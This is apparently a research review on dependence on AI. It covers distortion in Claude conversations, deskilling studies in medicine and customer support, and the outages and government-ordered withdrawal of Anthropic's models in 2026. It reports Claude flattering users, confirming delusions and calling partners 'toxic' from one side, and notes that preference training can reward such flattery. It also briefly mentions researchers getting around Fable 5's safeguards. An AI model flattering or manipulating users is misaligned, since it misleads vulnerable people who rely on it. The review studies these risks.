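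Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they did next. They compare this potential to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows far more. The doctor could easily lead the patient into a choice the patient would not want, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, a user who lets Claude decide whether to leave a partner has given it a lot of influence, but may still make the choice that is right for them.

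The researchers also counted conversations with signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. These could include conversations with only moderate potential for distortion, so the last column is not a share of the one before it.

| What could be distorted | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
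| Value judgements | The user regularly leaves moral judgements to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues tracked vulnerability, which is not itself a distortion, because it might make distortion more likely.

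The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people used mostly for personal matters could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved identically.

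The false beliefs usually started with the user, who described a suspicion, asked whether it was crazy, and got enthusiastic agreement from Claude. In the worst cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were stalking the user. In conversations about relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Some users asked it to write every message to someone they were dating and to tell them when to send it.

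People seem to notice a distorted action more readily than a distorted belief. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude soon regretted them, and the researchers recorded comments such as "it wasn't me". These users could see from the recipient's reaction that something was wrong. But most users who adopted a false belief kept believing it, even after ending a relationship or losing money over it. Dependence makes an AI failure harder to notice in these cases because the user has asked the faulty system to check their own thinking.

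The researchers also looked for signs that users couldn't cope without Claude. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence of this kind, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. Distortion was more common where users were dependent, attached, vulnerable or treated Claude as an authority. But the same AI model rated distortion and these other factors from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed alarming overall may have received high ratings on several at once.

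These rates are rough. When the researchers checked the AI's ratings against people's, over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. That standard counts a "severe" rating as agreement when a person had said "moderate", which matters a lot when severe cases are so rare. The counts of real distortion are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report that they regret its advice.

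### What users' approval rewards

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated interactions and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. Conversations in which a user had taken on a false belief also did better than average, while those with signs of a distorted value judgement or action did much worse, probably because such signs often include regret.

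Ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. In a common method, people compare answers, a second model called a preference model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer being told they are right to being asked what they think, the chatbot can learn to flatter them. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which flattery from AI made people less willing to resolve a quarrel.

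The timing of a rating matters too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions lost most of their advantage within a month. A company that collected ratings after a single conversation would overestimate how much people like a friendly chatbot in the long run, and would miss the attachment that builds up over weeks.

Another reading of the ratings is that people sometimes want to defer and are right to. Someone exhausted by a family dispute may be glad to get a clear answer and a ready-to-send message, just as they might welcome firm advice from a trusted friend. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and that deferring is not harmful in itself. On this view, a chatbot that kept telling people to decide for themselves would be less helpful and no safer.

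We can't tell from the ratings which interpretation is right, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. A better test would give some users a direct verdict and others help working out their own view, then ask both groups a few months later whether they were happy with what they did. The favourable ratings of conversations involving false beliefs are harder to defend as informed choices, because people can't sensibly approve of an error they haven't noticed.

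Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would favour answers that encourage people to defer. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and checked whether picking the answers that the preference model scored highest changed how many encouraged deference. It made little difference, so this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it wouldn't have corrected it either. A model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do worse, but Sharma and colleagues did not train one.

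### The rise during 2025

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise is a plausible cause. But the share kept rising gradually over several months, and a change in the model's behaviour alone should have shown up almost at once.

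Sharma and colleagues found that people talked to Claude more about relationships and other high-risk topics as the year went on. That shift doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it, or more vulnerable people may have started to use it or to rate it.

Better models could have raised the share of risky conversations without any change in their number. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about simple failures and 30 are risky. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate 750 conversations, and the same 30 risky ones make up 4% of the total instead of 3%. To find the cause, Anthropic would need a random sample of all conversations from each month, but it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so only the rated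 ones remained.

### From small rates to numbers of people

The best-known estimate of emotional dependence on ChatGPT comes from its maker, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was looking for people whose attachment comes at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

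Together, these two figures suggest that most messages from attached users show no signs of attachment. The share that does would be about 20% if these users send as many messages as everyone else, and about 4% if they send five times as many.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve, because it is looking for something very rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are truly attached, and OpenAI's system catches 800 of them but also wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000. It would flag 1,500 people, or 0.15%, nearly half of them wrongly. Experts also disagree about what a good response looks like. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

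In the same announcement, OpenAI said that a new version of GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. This figure measures the chatbot's replies, such as whether they encourage people to see their friends, not whether users became less dependent. OpenAI's more recent safety work on spotting risks that emerge over time covers self-harm and harm to others but not emotional reliance.

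ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate, so about 1.2 million of them would have shown signs of heightened attachment in a given week. At the same rate, the number would be 1.8 million among the 1.2 billion people who use it now. Far more people turn to AI for comfort. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, 8% had used AI for company or emotional support at least weekly.

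The rates for Claude describe conversations, so they can't be converted into numbers of people in the same way. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. They could come from 76,000 people who had one such conversation each, or from 7,600 people who had ten each. If 50 million people used the chatbot that day, the first case would affect 0.15% of them and the second 0.015%.

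A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed signs of attachment every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million, all with a lasting problem. If different users did each week, the total would be about 62 million, most of whom might have relied on a chatbot during one bad week and then stopped. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by following the same accounts over time, and lawmakers writing rules for companion chatbots would need to know which is closer to the truth.

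## Skills and output in workplaces that use AI

In workplaces that researchers have studied, AI has often raised output, especially among beginners. At one call centre, workers who had used AI for several months were still faster when it was down. The main evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from Polish doctors, who found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced it. A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. If AI caused the Polish decline, it may have temporarily made the doctors less attentive, rather than less skilled.

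### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

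The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after it arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
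| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The drop was about as large after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation than doctors forgetting within three months what they had practised for decades.

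### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients may have changed during the study, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics used the freed-up appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

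The results with AI switched on give some support to this explanation. If the patients had stayed the same and AI helped, detection on AI days should have risen above the earlier rate of 28.4%. It was 25.3%, although the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients would lower detection on days with and without AI, but so would a general decline in doctors' attention, and the study provides no way to distinguish the two.

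Five of the 19 doctors also account for about two-thirds of the fall in detections. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they started highest, as they would if those clinics had been lucky in the first three months, but this kind of luck doesn't explain why rates fell at all four clinics.

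The study has no figures on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI weakens clinicians' unaided skills and found only this study.

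### A trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which can be measured without a laboratory test.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
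| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed detectably from its starting level, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the estimate was precise enough that a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

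The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided detection may dip while doctors are using AI regularly and recover after they stop. That would be a temporary drop rather than the loss of an established skill. But nobody tested the Norwegians without AI during the middle phase, so the trial can't show whether their unaided detection dipped.

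The evidence on the beginners is weaker. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The group also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and might have improved more in that time without AI.

### What a hospital would need to know

AI's benefits look larger in randomised trials than in the Polish clinics. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital could compare this gain with the possible loss on days without AI. If AI is on for a share *s* of colonoscopies, raises detection by *g* points when on and lowers it by *l* points when off, the average change is:

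*sg* − (1 − *s*)*l*

With a gain of eight points when AI is on and a loss of six when it is off, the hospital benefits overall if it uses AI for more than 43% of colonoscopies. A hospital that uses AI for every patient and loses access to it for a few hours a year would benefit greatly, even if its doctors did much worse during those hours.

The eight-point gain may be an overestimate, however. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the trials also performed the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison, and that exposure to AI may have made them worse at those. If six of the eight points came from weaker unaided work, the true gain would be two points, and AI would have to be on 75% of the time for the hospital to break even. If the Polish figures reflected only the effect of AI, detection would be three points lower than before even with AI on, and the hospital could not break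 even however often it used the system. To find out which case applies, the hospital would need to know its doctors' detection rate before any of them used AI.

It would also need to know which extra growths doctors find with AI and which they miss without it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI mainly helps doctors find very small polyps, and that nobody yet knows whether this prevents deaths from cancer. The review also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which can mean extra procedures and worry without preventing cancer. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per unaided colonoscopy hardly changed, but these adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

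AI may help some doctors more than others. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first, because it did not detectably help experienced doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* likewise concludes that AI's value depends on how good doctors already are, and says a large trial called ACCEPT could show whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

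### Call-centre workers when the AI was down

The call-centre evidence is more encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during text chats, using an early OpenAI language model. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

The tool raised the number of problems that workers solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months of experience who used AI did as well as those with more than six months who didn't. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

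Workers could have made these gains by copying the AI's suggestions. To find out whether they had learned anything, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages of the tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Even without suggestions, workers finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before the company introduced AI. They showed little improvement during outages one month after getting the tool but a clear gain after three months, as one would expect if they were gradually learning from the suggestions.

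Workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start improved most during outages, and those who had often ignored them didn't improve at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people learned by trying a suggested reply and seeing how the customer reacted. But workers chose how closely to follow the tool, and those who followed it closely may already have been keener to learn.

The outage results are imprecise. Taken literally, they mean the tool saved less time when it was working (10% to 15%) than when it was down. The researchers note that outages were rare and that customers may have had different problems during them. They also had no record of whether workers solved the problem in each chat, so some of the faster chats may have been worse.

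Workers also got plenty of practice without the tool's help, because even on normal days it offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats. An accountant who approves an AI draft of every report doesn't get this practice or see a client's reaction to each sentence.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI made customer-service chats shorter and raised customers' ratings. It found no reduction in the number of customers who had to try again, and some evidence that AI disrupted the work of the best performers.

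In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best workers followed the AI's suggestions more over time, even though this made their work slightly worse. The tool seems to have worked by spreading these workers' habits to everyone else. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have fewer good examples of how to handle customers' new problems.

### What an interruption can measure

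When people suddenly lose access to AI, they may produce less because they no longer have its help, spend time finding a substitute, put work off until it returns, or have forgotten how to work without it. Only the last of these is a loss of skill. Most studies of interruptions can't separate these causes because they compare people's output with what they produced just before the interruption, with AI.

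Suppose an accountant wrote ten reports a month before using AI, fifteen with it, and only eight in a month when the service was down. Output fell by seven reports, but five of those were the gain from using AI, so the accountant is two below the original level. If they are back to ten after another month without AI, the shortfall came from adjusting to work without it. If they are still writing eight after months of practice, they have probably lost some skill.

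The Polish and call-centre studies are better evidence about skill than studies of bans and outages, because they compare people's unaided work with their work before AI arrived. The ban and outage studies are more useful for measuring how disruptive it is to lose AI suddenly, which matters for whether an organisation can survive a failure.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. OpenAI had released the chatbot only four months before the ban, so few people could have lost much skill by using it.

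*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and three other countries. It compares the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT with the first four after. In Italy, experienced programmers' total output hardly changed after the ban, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work, and were about 10% more likely to be active on each of the first two days.

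An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found a bigger disruption on a different measure. Programmers who belonged to an organisation were half as likely to release software in the first two working days, but soon recovered. A two-day delay while programmers adjust does little harm if the release isn't urgent.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italians' output fell by 6.4% compared with the other two countries'. That average includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the Italians had been using it and only they were affected, those users' output would have fallen by about 19%.

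Contrary to the earlier study, Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised output most among novices. The results may differ because beginners managed for a few days on tasks they could already do, then missed the help when they reached harder ones. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures. Italians could get around the ban by using software that hid their location or by switching to another AI tool, so neither study shows what would happen if all AI disappeared.

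Bonabi and colleagues also report that the ban reduced "skill acquisition", measured by programmers' use of new programming languages, by 8.4%. But someone can use a new language by having a chatbot write the code, and may learn less that way, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. The fall shows that fewer people tried new languages during the ban, but it doesn't show that they learned less.

The ban also affected share prices. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that, during the ban, shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed companies. This measures investors' expectations rather than workers' output.

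### Outages and the loss of one model

ChatGPT outages seem to change what investors do within hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao concluded in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025) that many investors use the chatbot in ways that affect their trades. During eight major outages in 2023, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6%, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works. Investors may have been unable to analyse the news without ChatGPT, or they may have preferred to wait for it to come back.

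*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small diary study in which ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to go without chatbots for four working days. Some put tasks off until the study ended, some gave tasks up, and some accepted lower standards, such as less polished English in emails. They also felt that their work was more their own, and some found that asking a person helped more than asking a chatbot. One said they wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because they had never done one without ChatGPT.

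Studies that ask people to work without AI probably miss the most dependent people. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found that more software developers were declining to join its productivity study because they didn't want to work without AI. Some may be unable to manage without it, while others may just dislike working more slowly.

Losing one AI model is much less disruptive when another is available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 297 programmers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced its withdrawal. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test. They proposed an average of 4.8 code changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

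The share of these changes that became part of a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Over 90% of changes succeeded anyway, which left little room for improvement. This measure is also a poor guide to quality, because the programmers themselves approved 95% of the changes in a sample. They had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, which is too short a time to become dependent on it.

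Counting code can also exaggerate how much work depends on AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 programmers, found that successive AI tools together increased code updates by 180% but software releases by only about 30%. Much of the work between writing code and releasing it still limits how fast programmers finish. Without these tools, updates might fall sharply while releases fell much less.

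### Hiring and training beginners

A tool that gets beginners up to speed in two months could lead a company to hire more of them, because training costs less, or fewer, because each one does more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring, so their study can't show which happened.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used later payroll data from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and software development, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

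AI may not have caused all of that fall. The fall began around the time of ChatGPT's release, before most companies used AI much, and technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The researchers found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies and when they compared workers within the same company, which makes such explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

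*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) also found that American companies that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer junior staff than companies that didn't, mostly by hiring fewer rather than dismissing more. However, the companies that adopted AI may have differed in other ways that explain the gap. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or working hours in Denmark.

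If companies do hire fewer beginners, a shortage of skilled checkers could take years to appear. Suppose an office has 30 accountants, one of whom retires each year, and it stops hiring trainees. After five years it still has 25 people who learned to write reports without AI, and nothing seems wrong. After 15 years it has only 15, and it would need years to train replacements.

Hiring figures also don't measure what beginners learn on the job. A company could hire as many trainees as before but have them spend their days approving AI's work. A junior developer who gave up chatbots for Oh and colleagues' study said that habitually pasting in AI's code without understanding it had turned them into "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

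## AI services that failed or were withdrawn

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. In June, Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from every customer within hours of a US government order. There is little sign that either event caused serious loss. The outages were partial and lasted a few hours at most, and after the June order people could switch to an older model. But customers couldn't tell whether their backup services were independent of the ones that had failed, and foreign customers learned that another country's government could cut them off. OpenAI's attempt to replace GPT-4o in 2025 was different, because users protested and got back a model that was more prone to flattery than its replacement.

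### The outages of 3 September 2026

The table's times are in Pacific Time. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the times when Claude and Grok began to fail. Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) gives the length of Grok's outage. The other times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

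| Service | Company | Began | Ended | Duration | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Anthropic | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | 2 hours 53 minutes | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | SpaceXAI | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. | 34 minutes | A routing error |

The 34-minute figure for ChatGPT covers only the routing error. Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's status updates, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), shows that OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors and kept the incident open until 9:55 a.m. Ticong calculates that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, measured from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to the end of Claude's. If only the routing error is counted, the overlap is 34 minutes.

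Many people could still use the services during this time. Anthropic described a "partial outage" in a statement to Gizmodo (*All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*), and OpenAI said the routing error had locked out some users. Anthropic first listed seven models with problems, and five had recovered by 8:25 a.m., according to the company's updates in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026).

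Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini. Google did not confirm an outage, and CircleID found none in the company's public record for that day. Gemini may have slowed down as people switched to it from the other services, or users may have had unrelated problems that they would not normally have reported.

### Did the outages have a shared cause?

Nobody has established a link between the Claude and Grok outages. The strongest reason to suspect one is that Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI. In May it agreed to take "all of the compute capacity" at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. After the Grok outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that run AI on its machines. It did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes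 for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed.

Other details make the link less certain. Anthropic also runs its models on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines. A shared fault would then have to lie in something both sets of machines need, such as a power supply or a network connection.

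ChatGPT has no known connection to Memphis. Some people on social media suggested that users who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra traffic. Failures at the large cloud companies don't explain the outages either. ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally.

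As a rough calculation with invented figures, suppose that ChatGPT and Grok each have two incidents a week at random times, and that Claude has 30 three-hour outages a year. The chance that a ChatGPT incident begins during a given Claude outage is about 3.6%, so this would happen about once a year. The chance that a Grok incident begins within ten minutes of the start of a given Claude outage is about 0.4%, so this would happen about once in eight years. On these figures, ChatGPT's failure looks like a coincidence, but Grok's timing is harder to explain that way.

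The calculation probably underestimates how often outages coincide by chance. Outages are more likely at certain times, because traffic climbs on weekday mornings and engineers tend to change their systems during working hours. The timing is a reason to investigate a shared cause, but only Anthropic and SpaceXAI have the records that would show whether there was one.

### Why customers couldn't check their backup

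An accounts office might use Claude to draft its reports and keep a Grok account as a backup. The two models come from rival companies, but to find out whether the backup is independent, the office would also need to know which data centres handle its requests to each model and what those data centres have in common.

Customers can rarely find out which data centres handle their requests. The deal over Colossus 1 was public, so a careful office could have guessed that Claude and Grok might fail together. But it couldn't have known whether its own requests went to Colossus 1 in Memphis or to one of Anthropic's other suppliers. An AI company can also move its traffic between data centres without telling anyone, so even correct information can be out of date within months.

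Status pages show customers that a service has a problem but usually explain little about the cause. Duke University's IT department (Duke OIT) used such pages to follow the September outages. Its notice to users, *AI* (2026), reported OpenAI's problems first and added Claude's at 8:29 a.m. Pacific Time, two hours after Anthropic had announced them. Anyone at Duke who had switched from ChatGPT to Claude in the meantime might have thought the problem was on their end.

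If Claude and Grok failed together by chance that morning, Grok is still a good backup, but if they share a weak point, the office could be without both far more often than it expects. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses can't judge how likely such failures are to recur when the suppliers haven't established a cause.

### OpenAI's outages in July 2026

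OpenAI gave much fuller explanations for three outages that July. Two resulted from its own mistakes. On 14 July, some people couldn't load ChatGPT's website for about 40 minutes. OpenAI had changed how it distributed web traffic and accidentally overloaded a small group of machines by sending them too much of it (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) explains that on 25 July, engineers introduced settings that didn't work with a system that supplied user data. As a result, people had trouble logging in to ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the service that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. The engineers restored the old settings after 51 minutes. About an hour and a half later, an automatic process put the faulty settings back because a bug had disabled the block engineers had set up to prevent this. The second failure lasted 34 minutes.

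OpenAI (2026) traced the outage of 23 July to an infrastructure supplier that it did not name. The supplier's automated maintenance system worked on more network equipment than it should have, which removed the routes that traffic used to enter and leave one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but then the supplier's defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a system with traffic, began to discard OpenAI's traffic in other regions too. The disruption ended 6 hours and 42 minutes after it began.

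The three outages lasted up to 8 hours and 47 minutes in total, about 1.2% of the month, and the supplier's failure accounted for three-quarters of that time. Any other AI company that used the same supplier could have gone down at the same time as OpenAI. Three outages are too few to show how often suppliers are to blame, and OpenAI had other problems too. The 25 July outage was its fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

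In each of the two later outages, an automatic system meant to help caused the second stage. The supplier's defences discarded real users' traffic, and OpenAI's deployment system undid its engineers' repair. These outages illustrate why the people in charge of automation need a reliable way to override it. OpenAI's engineers could reverse their own settings, but on 23 July they had to ask the supplier to change its defences.

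### What the outages cost

None of the three companies published a figure for how many requests failed on 3 September. Most of what people wrote about the harm was complaint or prediction. Dai listed lost revenue, delayed decisions and unhappy customers as possible effects of downtime on a business, but he had not measured what happened.

Complaint counts are little better. Pulsetic recorded a peak of 185 user reports an hour for Claude and 11 for ChatGPT, which has far more users. The counts differ partly because Claude's outage was longer and more severe, but they also depend on which users visit Pulsetic's site. A programmer whose work has stopped is more likely to report an outage than someone looking up a recipe.

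During the worst five minutes of an earlier outage, OpenAI measured a fall of about 35% in successful requests in ChatGPT conversations. It also found that traffic rose temporarily as people, or their software, retried failed requests. Some of these retries would have succeeded a few minutes later, so the share of work that people lost for good was probably smaller than 35%. The modest fall in share trading during ChatGPT outages in 2023 also suggests that outages change what people do without stopping most of it.

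Most work also doesn't involve AI, so even if every chatbot had failed that morning, most people's work would not have been affected. Outages disrupt the work of a minority, some of whom have no quick alternative. Ticong notes that software built to use only one company's models may not work until the service returns or an engineer connects it to another company's models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

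Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, had set his computer to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

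The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a strong interest in making the problem look small, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department often sends private orders about exports of computer chips to particular customers, but had never issued one this broad.

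The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the Amazon researchers' method over 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

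### What the withdrawal can show about dependence

Customers had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available throughout. The error message Willison received included an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

Most of the programmers in Hua's study did so, with little effect on their output. This is the only measurement described here of how the withdrawal affected people's work, and it can't show how the programmers would have managed without any AI.

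A withdrawal of older models would be a better test of dependence. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some of those agencies may have had time to build Claude into their work. Comparing how long they took to complete the same tasks before and after the order would be much more informative than the June withdrawal.

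The June case is better evidence about how easily people can stop using a suspect model. Stopping caused little disruption because hardly anyone had come to need the new models, so even a small chance of a fault could justify it. If the government had discovered the same weakness two years later, after banks and hospitals had built Fable 5 into their systems, it might have hesitated or had to allow exceptions.

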